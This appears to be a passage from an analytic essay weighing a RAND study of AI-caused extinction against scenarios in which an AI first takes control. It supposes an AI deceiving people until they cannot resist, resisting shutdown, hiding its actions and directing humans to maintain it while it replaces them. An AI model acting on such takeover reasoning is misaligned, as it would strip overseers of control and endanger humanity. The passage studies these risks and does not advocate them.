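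One reader of the Observatory's post objected that it unfairly changes the question, because RAND had deliberately studied methods of extinction. This is a fair defence of the study, which answers its own question about direct attacks. But Vermeer's broader claim that it would be "very hard" for an AI to kill everyone needs more support, because an AI that took control first could avoid several of the difficulties he describes.

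| Requirement | In a direct attack | If the AI takes control first |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of extinction | Needed from the start | Not needed to take control, and could develop later |
| Control of physical systems | Needed for the chosen method | Needed much more broadly, over governments, armies and industry |
| Persuasion and deception | Needed until the attack succeeds | Needed until people can no longer resist |
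| Survival without maintainers | Needed while survivors remain to be killed | Not needed until the AI stops relying on human workers |

The fourth requirement changes most if the AI takes control first. An AI that controlled a working society could order people to maintain its computers while they built robots to replace themselves. It would also have decades to find isolated communities. These were the hardest physical problems in the disease case, and the AI would no longer have a deadline for solving them.

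The second requirement is harder to meet if the AI wants to rule, because it has to prevent every major government from stopping it, while a direct attack might need just one kind of factory or weapon. A takeover therefore raises the problems of military force again, including opponents who adapt and countries that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Observatory shows that extinction could follow from a takeover, but it doesn't demonstrate that a takeover is feasible, and it describes its own account of one as speculative.

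In early 2026, the International AI Safety Report found that existing AI systems could not cause people to lose control of them, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes. To do so, the systems would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The July attack on Hugging Face showed progress on some of these skills, but OpenAI could still stop the agents involved.

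### Whether extinction would follow a takeover

In a comment under the Observatory's post, a defender of its argument writes that an AI in control would have "billions of years" to carry out its plans. More time makes extinction more likely only if the danger persists. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) contains a way to express this. If *m*(*s*) is the rate at which extinction threatens humanity at time *s* after a takeover, the probability that people are still alive at time *t* is

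*M*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *m*(*s*) d*s*)

If the risk of extinction stays at 1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving for a century and about a 0.005% chance of surviving for a thousand years. If the risk starts at 1% a year but halves every 50 years, humanity has about a 49% chance of surviving indefinitely. A hostile AI would pose this kind of declining risk if it later lost interest in killing people or if people eventually overthrew it.

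The RAND team writes that extinction is not plausible in any of its three cases unless somebody intends it. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disagrees about AI in general, arguing in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people would still destroy them. People have driven many species extinct without wanting to, for example by turning their habitats into farmland.

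The two positions concern different circumstances. RAND considers an AI that starts in today's world, where finding the last survivors would take deliberate effort. An AI that already had control might cover the planet with factories and power plants, and the heat could kill people even if the AI wasn't looking for them. The first requirement is therefore reasonable for a direct attack, but it doesn't apply to an AI that already controls a rapidly growing industry.

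Even so, extinction might not follow. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years, mostly from industrial expansion. He puts the chance of extinction lower than Soares would because keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, which an AI that cared about people even slightly might accept.

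Greenblatt describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the answer depends heavily on what such an AI would want. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small reason to keep people alive. One reader who accepted the form of the argument put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%, which would make extinction far more likely.

He also suggests in his notes that an AI only just strong enough to take over might kill more people in the process than a much stronger one, because it would have more to fear from those it left alive.

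### Outcomes and technologies that RAND excluded

RAND's definition of success excluded a collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control if people survived. Sienicki and Sienicki count both as existential outcomes if they are irreversible. RAND's researchers have also disagreed about the wider danger. On a RAND panel described in The Debrief's *Navigating humanity's greatest challenge yet*, Nidhi Kalra stressed how resilient humans have been, while Benjamin Boudreaux regarded AI as a threat to humanity's future and said that death was only one form that threat could take.

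Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total probability of an existential outcome into two parts:

*p* = *p*_cat(1 − *Q*_cat) + *p*_other

Here *p*_cat is the probability of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, *Q*_cat is the probability of then avoiding every permanent outcome, and *p*_other is the probability of a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe. If *p*_cat is 10% and *Q*_cat is 98%, the first part is 0.2%. If people also have a 2% chance of gradually and permanently losing control without such a catastrophe, the second part is ten times as large. This invented example illustrates how reassuring findings about survival after a disaster could leave most of the risk unexamined.

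People quoting estimates of AI "doom" often mix these outcomes. Axios reports that some people use the word for extinction, while others include collapse or loss of control. It also reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the probability of doom at 10% to 20% and calls such figures wild guesses. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, just over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Because that wording includes disempowerment, these respondents could accept all of RAND's findings on nuclear war and disease without changing their answer.

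RAND also left out technologies that nobody has invented. The Observatory complains that the team tried to guess the plans of something much smarter than themselves, and gave no reason why an AI would keep to three familiar methods. One reader replied that a critic should then name a method that would work. Argument can't settle this, because studying three methods can't rule out a fourth, and nobody can check an unspecified weapon for flaws. Even an entirely new weapon would need materials, testing and production, and would have to reach people in isolated places. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects rapid progress to bring new destructive technologies, but even its warning about engineered disease is that a single release could kill *most* people, and only if there were no substantial preparations, such as stockpiles of protective suits.

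Vermeer opposes halting AI development because he thinks people should not give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. That argument is weaker against a temporary pause, which would only delay the benefits. He also recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. The first three would make direct attacks harder for both human groups and an AI, but they would do much less to stop an AI that took control before it killed anyone.
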